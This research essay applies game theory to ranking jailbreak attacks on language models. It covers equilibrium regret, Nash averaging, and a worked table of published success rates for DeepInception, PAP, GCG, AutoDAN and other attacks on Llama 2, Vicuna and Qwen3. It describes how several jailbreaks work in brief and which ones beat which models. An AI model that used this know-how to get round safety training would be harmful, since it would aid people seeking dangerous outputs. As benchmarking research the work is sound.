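The toy game's value of about 0.47 holds when neither side sees the other's choice. If the attacker sees which defence is in place, it uses A against the filter and succeeds 80% of the time, or B against the retrained model and succeeds 60% of the time. The defender's best choice is then the retrained model, and the attacker gets 0.60. If the defender instead sees the attack before picking a defence, the attacker's best choice is B, and it gets only 0.30.

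The order of moves changes how A and B rank as well as the value of the game. A and B tie when both sides move simultaneously, but when the attacker moves second, the defender chooses the retrained model, against which B succeeds three times as often as A.

The table can also represent an attacker who sees the defence before choosing an attack, by adding the single strategy "use A against the filter and B against the retrained model". Its row is 0.8 and 0.6, at least as good as A or B against either target, and adding it to the simultaneous game raises the value to 0.60. An adaptive attack, which is tuned to the defence it faces, is a strategy of this kind.

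The attacker's payoff depends on whether it sees the defence itself or only the odds. If the defender publicly commits to using the filter with probability $4/9$ and the attacker doesn't see the outcome of the draw, the attacker still gets only 0.47. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that in two-player zero-sum games, committing first to a mixed strategy gives the same result as moving simultaneously. A system at Los Angeles International Airport relies on this when it randomises police checkpoints and dog patrols, on the assumption that an attacker may watch long enough to learn the pattern.

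Outside zero-sum games, committing first can be an advantage. In an example game from Korzhyk and colleagues, a player who commits to choosing between two moves with equal probability earns 2.5 on average, compared with 1 when both players move simultaneously.

For most deployed chatbots, the attacker moves second. The developer releases a version that anyone with an account can probe, and it may stay unchanged for weeks. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers should test defences against attackers who adapt to them. Models with public weights are an even clearer case, since attackers can study a copy for as long as they like.

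A randomising defender is a realistic model for a service that sends users to one of several versions with different defences. But if the service draws again for each session, an attacker using A can keep trying in new sessions. With a $4/9$ chance of the filter each time, five sessions include at least one with the filter about 95% of the time. If A works on the same 80% of goals whenever the filter is present, its success rate over five sessions is at least 0.76, far above 0.47. Drawing once per user prevents this, unless attackers can open new accounts.

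Simultaneous play fits attackers who cannot study the target beforehand. Korzhyk and colleagues note that it may be the more realistic model where security measures are hard to observe and learning about them takes considerable effort. This roughly describes someone who hides instructions in a web page, hoping that an unknown company's AI agent will read them, or a red team that must choose its attacks before it learns which defence the developer will ship.

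The order in which attacker and defender choose strategies is different from the order of turns in a conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) has the defender lead each round with a response and the attacker follow with a new prompt. Other games start the round with the attacker's prompt. In an empirical game, these turns all happen inside a single cell of the payoff matrix, because each strategy already includes a response to whatever the other side does.

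### Games in published work on attacks and defences

Researchers have already defined several games between attackers and defenders of language models, but they use these games to train models or to analyse attacks in theory, not to rank existing attack methods.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have one model play both roles. It rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. The game is zero-sum, and the defender's payoff is $-1$ for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal, and up to 1 for a safe and useful answer. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt.

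The proof of the safety guarantee uses the always-refusing defender, the same one that ruins a ranking. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff could be no better than $-1$. But the defender would get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that it was at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one. To discourage blanket refusal in practice, they also include harmless requests and reward the attacker whenever the defender refuses one.

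In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train separate attacker and defender models and treat the exchange as sequential, with the defender seeing the attacker's prompt before responding. They replace Nash equilibrium with *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback such as refusal always exists, every response the equilibrium defender might give is safe.

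The difference between Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection matters when defenders respond at random. Suppose a defender answers some prompt unsafely one time in ten, earning −1, and otherwise earns 0.5. Its average payoff is 0.35. If the attacker has a better prompt, it never sends this one, so in a Nash equilibrium the defender has no reason to fix the flaw. Subgame perfection rules the flaw out. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the earlier guarantee as one that holds only in expectation. Their own rewards keep the safety part of the game zero-sum and add a term for the format of the attacker's output.

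*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The paper swaps the rewards instead. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Both players are also penalized for straying from their starting models. These penalties make the equilibrium unique, so this game avoids the problem with X and Y. The trained attacker can be used on other models, so it could serve as a row in an empirical game.

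*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the attacker hides a harmful intent behind a combination of $k$ skills, such as metaphor or role-play. The defender moves first, dividing a limited amount of effort among pairs of one intent and one combination. The attacker then picks the combination that the defender detects least often. In the simplest version, effort against one combination does nothing against another, so the defender's position worsens quickly as the number of combinations grows, and 20 skills already give 1,140 combinations of three.

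Wu and colleagues prove that, in their model, this best-responding attacker does at least as well as any method that uses one fixed skill or uses feedback to search for good ones. Regret is measured against this kind of standard, the best that any attack could do against a given defender. In an empirical game the standard is lower, because it is set by the best attack in the table.

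## What regret means, with a worked example on published results

An attack's regret is how much worse it performs than the best alternative, so it depends on which targets the attack faces and which alternatives it is compared with. Researchers choose these differently but call all the resulting measures regret. At least four of these measures are relevant to red teaming, and an attack can do well on one and badly on another.

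As before, $u_{ij}$ is the success rate of attack $i$ on target $j$. If the attacker plays a mixed strategy $x$ and the defender a mixed strategy $y$, the expected success rate is $u(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,u_{ij}$. I write $u(i,y)$ when the attacker always uses attack $i$, and $u(x,j)$ when the defender always uses target $j$. The game is zero-sum until I reintroduce refusals below.

### Four quantities called regret

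*Exploitability* is the regret of a pair of mixed strategies, one for each side. The attacker's and the defender's possible gains from switching are

$$g_A=\max_i u(i,y)-u(x,y),\qquad g_D=u(x,y)-\min_j u(x,j),$$

and exploitability is the larger of the two. It is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. Suppose both sides in the toy game toss a coin to choose between their two options. The expected success rate is 0.475. The attacker could raise it by 0.025 by always using the story attack, and the defender could lower it by 0.075 by always using the retrained model, so exploitability is 0.075. Wellman and colleagues and Lanier and colleagues both take the larger gain, while Li and Wellman add the players' gains together, which here gives 0.10.

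Exploitability measures how close an analysis is to an equilibrium but does not rank attacks. It also covers only the alternatives the analyst allows. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) gives an example in which the equilibrium of a small game has more regret in the full game than any other pair of strategies from the small game.

*Equilibrium regret* scores a single attack. If $y^*$ is the defender's equilibrium mixture and $v$ is the value of the game, the equilibrium regret of attack $i$ is

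$$r_i=v-\sum_j y^*_j\,u_{ij}.$$

The sum is the weighted score from the discussion of averages, with the equilibrium probabilities as weights. Equilibrium regret therefore ranks attacks in the same order as that score, and subtracting the score from $v$ only adds how far each attack falls short of the best one. In the toy game, the story attack A and the cipher attack B have zero regret, and attack C has 0.12.

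*Per-target regret* compares an attack with the best attack on each target separately. An attack's worst case over the targets is

$$\rho_i=\max_j\Big(\max_k u_{kj}-u_{ij}\Big).$$

In the toy game, A falls short by 0 against the filter and 0.4 against the retrained model, B by 0.5 and 0, and C by 0.4 and 0.3. On worst-case per-target regret, C ties with A and beats B, although C is the only one of the three with any equilibrium regret. The measure has to use the worst case because averaging the shortfalls over targets would reproduce the usual ranking. Each attack's average shortfall equals a constant, the same for all attacks, minus its average success rate.

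Per-target regret compares an attack with the best an attacker could do knowing the target in advance, while equilibrium regret compares it with the best an attacker could do knowing only the odds of facing each target. Knowing the target can only help, so an attack's equilibrium regret is never larger than its worst-case per-target regret.

*Cumulative regret* scores a learner that chooses again and again. If the attacker uses attack $i_t$ against target $j_t$ in round $t$, its cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

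$$R_T=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_{i\,j_t}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_{i_t\,j_t}.$$

Suppose the toy defender uses the filter for six rounds and then the retrained model for four. An attacker who always uses A expects 5.6 successes, and one who always uses B expects 4.2, so always using B has a cumulative regret of 1.4. An attacker who switches from A to B after the sixth round expects 7.2. Their regret is $-1.6$ because regret is measured only against attackers who never switch.

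Cumulative regret matters for ranking attacks mainly because it can be used to compute equilibria. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) cites the standard result that in two-player zero-sum games, if both players' cumulative regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This happens because the players' gains from deviating from average play add up to the sum of their cumulative regrets divided by $T$. If each player has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, the exploitability of their average play is at most 0.02.

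This result assumes that every option is available in every round. *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) points out that it fails when options become unavailable at random, as they might for an attacker whose tools sometimes stop working. The paper instead compares the learner with a player who follows the best fixed ranking of options, always using the highest-ranked one available.

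A red team that tests attacks privately before choosing one may not mind failures during testing. Li and Wellman distinguish cumulative regret from *simple regret*, which counts only the shortfall of the final choice.

### Where equilibrium regret comes from

The idea of ranking programs this way comes from the Trading Agent Competition. In its supply-chain game, six programs run rival computer manufacturers for a simulated year, buying components and selling finished machines. Developers tested new programs against other programs, and the choice of these background programs could affect the results. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) argues that the background should be close to an equilibrium because, all else equal, stable combinations of strategies are more plausible.

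They found an equilibrium that mixed three programs from the 2006 tournament, then ranked eleven programs from 2005 and 2006 by how much a player would gain or lose by switching from the mixture to each one. They called this an "NE-response ranking", and later papers call the loss from switching *NE-regret*.

TacTex, the winner of the 2005 tournament, ranked last by regret. A player who switched to it would lose 5.96 million simulated dollars, compared with 0.57 million for Mertacor, which had finished third in the 2005 final. The ranking also suggested that the University of Michigan, where all three researchers worked, had entered the wrong version of its own program in the 2006 final. Its semi-final version was part of the equilibrium, but a player who switched to the version used in the final would lose 0.95 million.

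TacTex's last place is weaker evidence than it looks. In the tournament, TacTex could learn from one game to the next, but the public copy that Jordan and colleagues tested could not. The 2005 programs also played under 2006 rules that their developers had not designed for. A red-teaming benchmark would have the first problem if it froze an attack that normally adapts to its target.

Li and Wellman justify equilibrium regret more directly, saying that it focuses on performance against rational opponents. They argue that obviously flawed opponents should count for much less because a player is less likely to meet them in practice.

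Li and Wellman ranked 17 ways of producing a bargaining program by average payoff and by equilibrium regret. Three were crude baselines, one of which acted at random. In the game, two players divided a pool of goods that they valued differently. In one version, the method G-Search-IDPPO ranked third by average payoff but eighth by regret, while R-NaD ranked sixth by average payoff and third by regret. The top four by regret were the same in a second version that rewarded quick agreement. Li and Wellman conclude that success against weak strategies can distort averages.

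Their argument applies only partly to AI systems. Companies choose models for price, speed and ability as well as for resistance to attack, so an attacker may well face a poorly defended one. Li and Wellman allow for this by saying that an analyst with reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents. A red team studying harm across the market could weight targets by how many people use them.

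In 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied the approach to language models in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They compared nine language-model variants with trained and hand-written bargainers, estimated a game among them, found its equilibria, and measured regret, total welfare and envy in that setting. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had the lowest exploitability and the best balance of welfare and fairness. A rigid hand-written strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. In Li and Wellman's study, a strategy of the same name, which never accepts an offer, had among the highest regrets. A strategy that is poor overall can still be useful for finding a particular opponent's weakness.

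In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) used equilibrium regret to study programs that set prices for two competing firms. When a game had several equilibria, they chose the most even one, as Li and Wellman do. This convention is called Nash averaging. Among ten strategies, the one with the highest average payoff had zero regret. It started out willing to collude and adapted quickly. Luo and colleagues then built a game of twelve strategies, half of which started with more pessimistic estimates of future profit. The same strategy still had a high average payoff, but its regret rose to 0.010 because the new equilibrium consisted of strategies that could exploit it.

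Searches up to December 2026 found no published benchmark that ranks red-teaming methods for language models by equilibrium regret. *Game of Phones* (2026) comes close. It estimates a payoff table for language models playing phone scammers and the people who waste scammers' time, then computes the equilibrium. But it uses the equilibrium to judge whether the models have learned good tactics, and does not rank attack methods.

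### Eight attacks on three models

Nguyen and colleagues published success rates for every pairing of eight attacks with three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, which is enough to work out an example. They used the same 50 harmful requests throughout. Three of the attacks, PAIR, PAP and GCG, have come up already. The other five are:

- DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested layers of a science-fiction story;
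- low-resource languages, which translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and keeps the best result;
- ICA, which puts twenty examples of harmful questions and answers before the request;
- AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by a genetic search;
- rewriting, which has the target model itself rephrase the request over several rounds.

The success rates below come from a judge based on a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which rates whether a response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The rates differ under the study's other judges, and under simple keyword matching, low-resource languages would have zero equilibrium regret. The last three columns are new calculations from the published rates. Nguyen and colleagues did not analyse their results as a game.

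| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Average | Equilibrium regret | Worst per-target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.373 | 0 | 0.68 |
| PAP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.527 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| GCG | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.267 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| PAIR | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.207 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Low-resource languages | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.027 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
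| AutoDAN | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.367 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Rewriting | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.227 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| ICA | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.153 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| *Unmodified request* | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.080 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

DeepInception against Llama 2 is an equilibrium with a value of 0.30, because neither side gains by switching. If the defender uses Llama 2, the attacker does best with DeepInception, which has a success rate of 0.30, while the next best method, PAP, has 0.22. If the attacker uses DeepInception, the defender does best with Llama 2, since Vicuna would raise the success rate to 0.32 and Qwen3 to 0.50.

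This equilibrium is also unique. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, so every equilibrium mixture for the defender must be a best response to DeepInception, and Llama 2 is the only best response. Likewise, DeepInception is the attacker's only equilibrium strategy, because nothing else does as well against Llama 2.

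All the weight is on Llama 2, so each attack's equilibrium regret is 0.30 minus its success rate on that model. For PAP, that is $0.30-0.22=0.08$, or four goals out of 50. The results on Vicuna and Qwen3 helped to identify the equilibrium but don't otherwise affect the scores. For example, AutoDAN succeeds on 46% of goals against Qwen3 and ICA on 2%, yet both have the same equilibrium regret as sending the request unmodified.

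For worst-case per-target regret, the standards are 0.30 on Llama 2, 1.00 on Vicuna and 0.50 on Qwen3. PAP falls short of these by 0.08, 0 and 0.14, so its worst-case regret is 0.14, the lowest of the eight attacks. DeepInception matches the standard on Llama 2 and Qwen3 but falls short by 0.68 on Vicuna, so it ranks seventh. By success rate, PAP ranks first both on Vicuna and on average, while DeepInception ranks seventh on Vicuna and second on average.

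The attacks did not get the same number of attempts per goal. DeepInception had one response and PAP had the best of five, so extra attempts cannot explain DeepInception's lead on Llama 2, but they may explain some of PAP's lead elsewhere. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five responses per goal on Vicuna, its success rate rose from 32% to 66%, which would put it second on that model. They tested the five-response version only on Vicuna, so adding it to the table as a new row would leave two cells empty.

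### Why the two regrets disagree

Both rankings are valid because they suit attackers in different situations. DeepInception is the best choice for an attacker who expects the defender to pick the safest of the three models. PAP is the safer choice for an attacker who has to commit to one attack before learning which model it will face and wants to avoid a large missed opportunity.

The disagreement comes almost entirely from Vicuna. No attack can have a per-target regret above 0.30 on Llama 2, because none succeeds more than 30% of the time. On Vicuna, success rates run from 6% to 100%, so regret can be much larger, and six of the eight attacks have their worst per-target regret there. Without Vicuna, DeepInception would be best on both remaining models, so both kinds of regret would rank it first. It would also lead PAP on average, by 0.40 to 0.29. Worst-case per-target regret and uniform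 averages therefore share a weakness, which is that a target almost anyone can break may decide the ranking.

Equilibrium regret avoids this problem, but in this example it does so by reducing to a test on one target. That happens whenever the best attack on some target succeeds at least as often on every other target, provided that attack and target form the only equilibrium. The target does not have to be the hardest one for every attack. The low-resource language attack did slightly worse on Qwen3 than on Llama 2, but it is too weak on both for this to matter. A developer who had tested only Llama 2 would have produced the same ranking, but would have needed the results on the other two targets to know that Llama 2 was the defender's best choice.

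That choice also ignores wrongful refusals, which Nguyen and colleagues did not measure in this experiment. Against DeepInception, Llama 2 lets through only one goal fewer than Vicuna, a difference of 0.02. Suppose the penalty for wrongful refusals, $\beta f_j$ in the earlier payoff formula, is the same for Vicuna and Qwen3 but more than 0.02 higher for Llama 2. The defender would then prefer Vicuna against DeepInception, and the attacker would respond with PAP, which succeeds on every goal there. The new equilibrium is mixed. If the defender uses Llama 2 with probability $q$ and Vicuna otherwise, the two attacks do equally well when

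$$0.30q+0.32(1-q)=0.22q+1.00(1-q),$$

which gives $q=17/19$, or about 0.89. PAP's equilibrium regret falls from 0.08 to zero, and it ties with DeepInception. The tie holds for any extra penalty on Llama 2 between 0.02 and about 0.19. A modest difference in how often the models refuse harmless requests could therefore change which attacks count as the best, even with every success rate in the table unchanged.

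### Regret for a set of attacks

A red team usually runs several attacks, so it needs a score for a set as well as for each member. For a set $S$, the natural extension of equilibrium regret is

$$r(S)=v-\max_{i\in S}\sum_j y^*_j\,u_{ij}=\min_{i\in S} r_i.$$

The set's regret equals that of its best member. A set containing PAP and GCG has a regret of 0.08, the same as PAP alone, and adding methods to a set that contains DeepInception cannot lower its regret.

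This definition keeps the defender's mixture fixed, which can make a small set of attacks look better than it is. In the toy game, attack A has zero equilibrium regret. But a defender who knew that A was the attacker's only option would always use the retrained model, cutting A's success rate to 0.2, below the game's value of 0.47. To account for this, an analyst can solve the game again with only the attacks in $S$ and report how far its value falls.

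Per-target regret extends differently, because a red team that can try its attacks on the target first can keep whichever works best. The set's worst case is then

$$\rho(S)=\max_j\Big(\max_k u_{kj}-\max_{i\in S}u_{ij}\Big).$$

For DeepInception and PAP together, this is zero because one or the other is the best attack on each of the three models. No other pair reaches zero. Without a trial run, the red team can still choose between the two at random. Choosing PAP about 83% of the time and DeepInception the rest brings the worst-case expected regret to about 0.12, slightly below the 0.14 from using PAP alone.

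All these scores assume that the team ends up using one attack for the whole list of goals. It could instead run every attack on every goal and count a goal as broken if any of them works. The set's *combined success* on target $j$ is

$$C_j(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attack in }S\text{ succeeds on goal }g\text{ against target }j\big].$$

Combined success depends on how much the attacks overlap, so the totals in the table only set limits on it. On Llama 2, DeepInception succeeded on 15 goals and PAP on 11. Together they broke between 15 goals (30%), if DeepInception also broke every goal that PAP did, and 26 goals (52%), if there was no overlap. On Qwen3, the range is 50% to 86%. On Vicuna, combined success is exactly 100%, since PAP broke every goal by itself. For all eight attacks together on Llama 2, the range is 30% to 80%.

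The combined success of a set of attacks can exceed the value of the game, $v$, so subtracting it from $v$ can make regret negative. The consistent way to compare a set with single attacks is to add "run both attacks" as a new row, with its own budget of six responses per goal. If the successes of DeepInception and PAP overlap completely on Llama 2, the game's value stays at 0.30 and DeepInception still has zero regret. If their successes do not overlap on Llama 2 or Qwen3, the value rises to 0.52 and DeepInception's regret becomes 0.22.

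The best attack to add to a set is not always the one with the next-lowest regret. The same is true of success rates. PAP's 11 successes on Llama 2 might all be on goals that DeepInception had already broken, and GCG's nine might all be on goals that DeepInception had not broken. A red team that already had DeepInception would then gain nine goals from GCG and none from PAP, even though GCG has the higher regret. The published totals do not show which goals each attack broke.

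## How equilibrium weighting treats duplicates, weak targets and cycles

A benchmark's list of targets is partly arbitrary. If it includes five fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model, a uniform average counts that model's weaknesses five times. Equilibrium regret instead takes its weights from the defender's best choices, so the number of versions should not matter.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed *Nash averaging* to solve this problem for AI benchmarks in general. It sets up a game in which one player picks agents that should score well and the other picks tasks on which they do badly. An agent's rating is its expected score against the equilibrium mixture of tasks. If the agents are attacks and the tasks are targets, this rating is the weighted score that equilibrium regret subtracts from the value of the game, so the two give the same ranking.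 If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum_j y_j\log y_j$, which is largest when the probabilities are most even.

Balduzzi and colleagues want an evaluation method to have three properties, and argue that Nash averaging has them:

- *Invariance*: adding a copy of an agent or task changes nobody's rating.
- *Continuity*: after a small change in the payoffs, neither side can gain much by leaving the old equilibrium. This is a weak guarantee, because the new equilibrium may still be far from the old one.
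- *Interpretability*: simple cases come out as expected. If every score is just the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty, all the weight goes to the most skilled agents and the hardest tasks. If all agents have the same average score and all tasks are equally hard on average, the weights are uniform.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" illustrates invariance to duplicates with three programs that play each other. Program 1 beats program 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each about 99% of the time. The paper measures results in log-odds, where a win rate of 99% is 4.6 and a loss rate of 99% is −4.6, so all three programs average zero. Adding a copy of program 3 raises the average of program 2, which beats it, to 1.15 and lowers the average of program 1, which loses to it, to −1.15. The plain average now ranks program 2 first, although no program has changed. Nash averaging splits program 3's weight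 of $1/3$ between the two copies and still rates all the programs equally.

### Copies and weak targets in the worked table

The same thing happens with the eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3. If we add one copy of Vicuna to Nguyen and colleagues' results, AutoDAN's average rises from 0.367 to 0.435 and DeepInception's falls from 0.373 to 0.36, so the two swap places. Four extra copies of Qwen3 would also change the leader, putting DeepInception ahead of PAP by 0.446 to 0.431. The equilibrium regrets are the same in every case.

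They stay the same because a copy gives the defender no new option. The defender could move the combined weight of two copies onto the original, and every attack would succeed just as often. The copied models in the worked table have zero weight, but the argument also holds for models with positive weight. For example, the refusal penalty moved the defender to $17/19$ on Llama 2 and $2/19$ on Vicuna. With that penalty, a second Vicuna would share the $2/19$ with the first, and PAP and DeepInception would still tie.

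Weak targets get zero weight because the defender has better options. Every attack in the table succeeds more often on Vicuna than on Llama 2, so a defender who cares only about attack success never uses Vicuna. Adding a hundred models like it to a benchmark would not change any attack's regret. In the invented benchmark with 40 weak models and 9 strong ones, the defender would use a strong one, so attack Y would have zero regret and attack X would have 0.05, although X has the higher average. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should include every available task and agent, if computation allows.

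Worst-case per-target regret also doesn't change when exact copies of a target are added, since repeating a number doesn't change a maximum. But it doesn't limit the influence of weak targets like Vicuna.

### When there are several equilibria

Nash averaging's invariance has a gap. Consider three new attacks on two targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack D | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attack E | 0.20 | 0.10 |
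| Attack F | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The attacker always uses D, so the defender is indifferent between the targets and any mixture is an equilibrium. The mixture with the most entropy puts half the weight on each target, which gives E a regret of 0.15 and F a regret of 0.16. Adding a copy of target 2 changes the mixture with the most entropy to one third on each target, so target 2 and its copy together have $2/3$ of the weight. E's regret rises to 0.167 and F's falls to 0.14, which reverses their order. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that splitting a copied target's old weight between the copies gives an equilibrium of the larger game, but that equilibrium need not be the one with the most entropy.

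A copy can change which equilibrium the analyst selects. In a two-player zero-sum game, this can affect only attacks outside the support. When payoffs are not directly opposed or there are more than two players, it can change the whole ranking, because different equilibria can put different attacks first.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in leaderboards where two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. It treats the comparison as a three-player game. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses the prompt and scores higher the further apart the two answers are.

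One standard way to select an equilibrium starts with players who choose completely at random, then gradually reduces the randomness and follows the equilibrium as it moves. Copies distort the starting point. If a player has one option and nine copies of another, choosing at random puts 90% of the weight on the copied option. Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with *affinity entropy*, which takes account of how similar the options are. For exact copies, the version in their experiments reduces to

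$$1-\sum_g X_g^2,$$

where $X_g$ is the total weight on a group $g$ of identical options. It is largest when the groups have equal weight, however many copies each contains. For options that are merely similar, the full formula uses a similarity score between 0 and 1, which depends on how much their payoffs differ against randomly chosen opponents.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts. With no copies added, its ranking was close to that of Elo, the chess rating system that most language model leaderboards use, and only a few models moved a place or two. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. By 250 copies it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking with 500 copies. When they went back to ordinary entropy, copies changed the equilibrium ranking too. Gemini 1.5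 Pro was also the judge, and they warn that it may prefer its own answers. This makes its first place doubtful, but not the finding that copies changed the Elo ranking without changing the equilibrium ranking.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to select an equilibrium. They use *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies for all the players at once, and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability of combination $a$, and $G_p(a)$ the payoff of player $p$. The player's gain from committing to strategy $a'_p$ is

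$$\delta_p(a'_p)=\sum_a\sigma(a)\big[G_p(a'_p,a_{-p})-G_p(a)\big],$$

where $a_{-p}$ stands for the other players' strategies. A strategy's *deviation rating* is this gain at the strictest equilibrium, the one where deviating costs the most. To find it, Marris and colleagues make the largest gain as small as possible, fix the gains that cannot go lower, and repeat with the rest. Each step is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

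Many equilibria can share the same gains, but the gains are unique. A copied strategy only repeats an existing gain, which doesn't change the largest gain, so copies have no effect. In a two-player zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, an attack's deviation rating is the negative of its equilibrium regret. In the example with attacks D, E and F, the method gives E and F the same regret, about 0.155, with or without the copy of target 2.

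### Cycles

The chase in the two-attack toy game is a *cycle*: no attack is best, because each defence invites a different one.

Cycles also occur among real game-playing programs. Balduzzi and colleagues cite results for two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo gives each program a single number, so it cannot represent this cycle, and it predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

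When strategies beat each other in a cycle, their average scores depend mostly on which strategies the analyst included. Marris and colleagues show this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins pay more than others. Averaging over the three basic strategies ranked rock first. When they filled the population with mixed strategies close to paper, averaging ranked scissors first. The deviation ratings were equal in both cases.

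The worked table has no cycle, but adding the refusal penalty creates one. The defender then alternates between Llama 2 and Vicuna, while the attacker alternates between DeepInception and PAP.

Fang and colleagues' larger comparison may contain another cycle. JAIL-CON-CIT broke GPT-5.1 but not GPT-OSS-120B, while Mousetrap broke GPT-OSS-120B. If Mousetrap does worse on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-OSS-120B, each model is the better defence against the attack that broke the other.

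### Evidence from a trained red-teaming game

In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) claim to have found evidence of cycles in red teaming. They worried that an attacker trained against one fixed defender learns to repeat itself. In one of their examples, 55% of such an attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23% were about killing.

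They instead trained a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all from the same three-billion-parameter model. Each dialogue has three rounds. The first attack comes from a set of human-written prompts, and the attacker model writes the next two. A separate model scores the toxicity of each reply. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

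Ma and colleagues train a new attacker against the current mixture of defenders in each iteration, and a new defender against the current mixture of attackers. They add both to the populations, fill in the new cells of the payoff table, and solve for new mixtures. Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 toxicity points (not success rates). The attackers beat a defender that had trained against one fixed opponent, and the defenders beat an attacker trained the same way.

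They hypothesize that the game is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the top, because cycles are common among middling strategies and rare among the best. Their evidence is that the spread of payoffs in the table first grew during training and then shrank.

This is weak evidence, because the spread can rise and fall without any cycle. Suppose one attack succeeds half the time on the first defender and never on any later one. The standard deviation of its success rate is 0 with one defender, 0.25 with two, and 0.15 with ten. A more direct test would be to look for a cycle in the payoff table. The success rates that Ma and colleagues report look more like steady progress, with later attackers generally stronger and later defenders generally safer. Their populations also descend from a single small model, so they provide little evidence about attacks as different as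 a cipher and a story.

Later work still uses populations but does not test for cycles directly. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, train populations of attackers and defenders for code security and jailbreaks because they find that a single pair collapses onto one strategy. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreaking strategy against the whole defender population rather than just the best defender. If that score is a plain average, duplicates become a serious problem, because evolution fills a population with slight variations on whatever worked last.

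### Objections to equilibrium weights

All the attacks in the equilibrium's support have zero regret, so equilibrium regret cannot rank them. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, human players tied for first place with several programs. Marris and colleagues got a four-way tie among language models on a benchmark of 18 tasks, with each of the four strong on a different task. They argue that such ties are justified because, when no model is best at everything, ranking the leaders requires a further assumption about which tasks matter. A model that was best at every task would still come first.

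A tie is useful to a red team because the tied attacks are the ones to keep. If the team can keep only one, it can compare how far the value of the game to the attacker falls when each attack is removed. In the toy game, the value falls by about 0.17 without the story attack and by about 0.27 without the cipher attack, so the cipher attack is more important. But this tie-breaker is not invariant to copies. If the table contained a renamed copy of the cipher attack, removing just one version would not change the value.

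Another objection is that the equilibrium may put all its weight on a few targets. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) ran Nash averaging on eight agents and 54 Atari games, and only four games received any weight. When they added a random player and human scores, four games again received all the weight, but only one was from the original four. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks, only two tasks received weight. Most of it went to the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 ended up tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

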